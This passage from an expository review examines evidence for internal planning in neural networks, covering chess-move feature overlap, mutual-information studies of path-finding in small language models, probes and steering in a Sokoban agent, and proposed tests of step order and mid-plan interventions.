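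Lin and colleagues found little interaction between the network's calculations for different moves. For each position, they identified the 100 features with the greatest influence on each of the top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of the combined set. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move more, on average, than those for the other move. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, the average effects were 67.1% and 1.8%, respectively. This suggests that the network scores candidate moves largely in parallel, and that the final probabilities determine which one it chooses.

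### Shared causes in a path-finding task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for multi-step planning in small language models they had trained. They trained an encoder, rather than ordinary probes, to compress a prompt's activations into one of 256 codes, and a decoder to reconstruct the activations from that code. A second encoder assigned one of 64 codes to the model's final-layer activation at each later position.

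They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information between the prompt's code $Z_A$ and a later code $Z_B$:

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

This measure is zero if the prompt's code gives no information about the later code. The researchers divided each result by the highest value in the same experiment, so the results can be compared across distances but do not measure the total amount of planning.

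In sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues infer that the model had a short horizon. In a path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections of a random graph in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. The mutual information stayed high along the route. In the shorter version, which had two nodes between the start and the goal, it was higher for the one nearer the goal. They suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

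However, the prompt contains the whole graph, and the graph determines which routes are correct. The graph is a common cause of the activations on the prompt and the later activations. Compression doesn't remove this common cause, even though the encoders never receive the answer as a label.

The way the researchers built the graphs could produce the same result without any planning. In the shorter task, only two nodes connect to the goal, while at least four connect to the start. Each node in between has one of 26 possible labels, so identifying it takes $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. A summary that records only the goal's two neighbours narrows the last step to two options, which supplies about 3.7 bits. A summary of the start's neighbours leaves at least four options for the first step, so it supplies at most 2.7 bits. The later node is therefore easier to predict even if the model hasn't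 traced a route.

To test whether models consider alternatives, the researchers gave each graph two correct routes and added decoys that lead elsewhere. For the cases the model solved, they divided the mutual information between the prompt and the correct route the model didn't use by the mutual information between the prompt and a decoy.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
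|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models retain information about correct routes they don't take. They built the routes from separate nodes to rule out overlap as an explanation. But the unused correct route also ends beside the goal, while the decoy doesn't, so a simple record of the goal's neighbours would again favour the correct route. A better decoy would begin beside the goal and stop just short of the start.

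They did not intervene on the activations, so a model could represent the unused route without using that representation to choose. They acknowledge that mutual information does not directly measure planning. The fall in the grammar task is equally hard to interpret, because words further away are harder to predict from the start of a sentence whether or not a model plans them.

### Networks whose plans researchers can change

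Stronger evidence of a plan comes from recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one move to the next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. The agent learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of the game.

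The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the visible board around the square. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent began with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent to form and carry out a different plan by altering these representations. Taufeeque and colleagues had already found that such agents perform better with extra computation, as we would also expect if they plan.

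The arrows capture some of the order, since each one leads to the next square. They don't show which box the agent will push first, so a claim about that would need its own test.

*Thinking into the Future* describes transformers that could serve as a positive control. Before writing a token, the model feeds its final activation back in as an extra input and repeats this several times. Training pushes the first internal step to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The internal steps can all attend to one another, so a later one can revise an earlier one. In a small Sudoku, for instance, the first empty cell might allow a 1 or a 3, but if a later cell has to be a 3, the first may have to be a 1.

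These models solved 35.5% of full-sized Sudoku puzzles. Ordinary models solved 12.5%, as did models given extra blank tokens to allow more computation. In mazes the gain was small, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

Training assigns each internal step in these models to a known future token, so a test for ordered steps should find order in them. If it doesn't, the test is too insensitive. But training a model to predict later tokens doesn't guarantee that it uses those predictions to choose the next one. To check, researchers could block attention from the first internal step to the later ones and see whether the choice changes. These models are also easier to test than an ordinary language model, which might store several future steps in one activation instead of giving each its own position.

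### Order, matched positions and changes to a middle step

A test of order should keep the set of future steps and shuffle only their sequence. Suppose that researchers have trained a separate decoder for each step, and that the decoder for step $k$ gives a candidate $s$ the probability $p_k(s)$. If the model's actual steps are $s_1,\ldots,s_K$, any ordering $\pi$ of them has the score

$$S(\pi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(s_{\pi(k)}).$$

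If the activations represent the order of the steps, the true sequence should usually score higher than the shuffled ones. Three steps have six possible orders, so a decoder that identifies the steps but not their order will rank the true order first about 17% of the time by chance. A single three-step example therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, so researchers would have to combine many examples.

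Some orders are also easy to guess. In chess puzzles, sacrifices tend to come early and checkmate comes last, so a decoder could order the moves correctly from their type alone. Researchers should train a second decoder that receives the unordered steps but no activations. If the decoder with activations ranks the true order first in 45% of cases and the one without them does so in 40%, the activations add only five percentage points. It is better to use tasks where the same steps occur in both orders, such as directions that pass the church before the bridge in one text and after it in another.

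To separate calculation from familiar patterns, researchers need positions that look alike but have different best lines. The altered chess positions of Jenner and colleagues are a good starting point, because changing one piece ruins the winning move but has little effect on the small network. Researchers could run the original probe on the altered positions where Leela finds the new best line. If the probe still predicts the rook's move to h4, it is probably detecting the familiar pattern. If it predicts the third move of the new line, that explanation is much less likely. In the path-finding task, researchers could keep the connections around the start and the goal and rewire only the middle of the graph.

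The steps a model lays out in order may still have no effect on its choice. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tested this in the reasoning that language models write before choosing a move in a board game. Removing the paragraphs about moves further ahead had a negligible effect on the chosen move. A similar experiment on activations would change one step in the middle of a supposed plan and check whether the later steps change to match.

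Suppose a graph has two correct routes, 1–a–b–c–d–2 and 1–e–f–g–h–2, and the model is about to write the first. Researchers could replace its representation of b with one of f. If the steps depend on one another, the representations of c and d should change to g and h, and the first step may change from a to e. If the model represents each node independently, only b should change.

The researchers would have to decode the later steps before the model writes anything, because once f appears in the text, the model can find g by rereading the graph, without a plan. They would also need a wrong-target control, in which they replace b with a node that is on neither route and check that c and d don't change to g and h.
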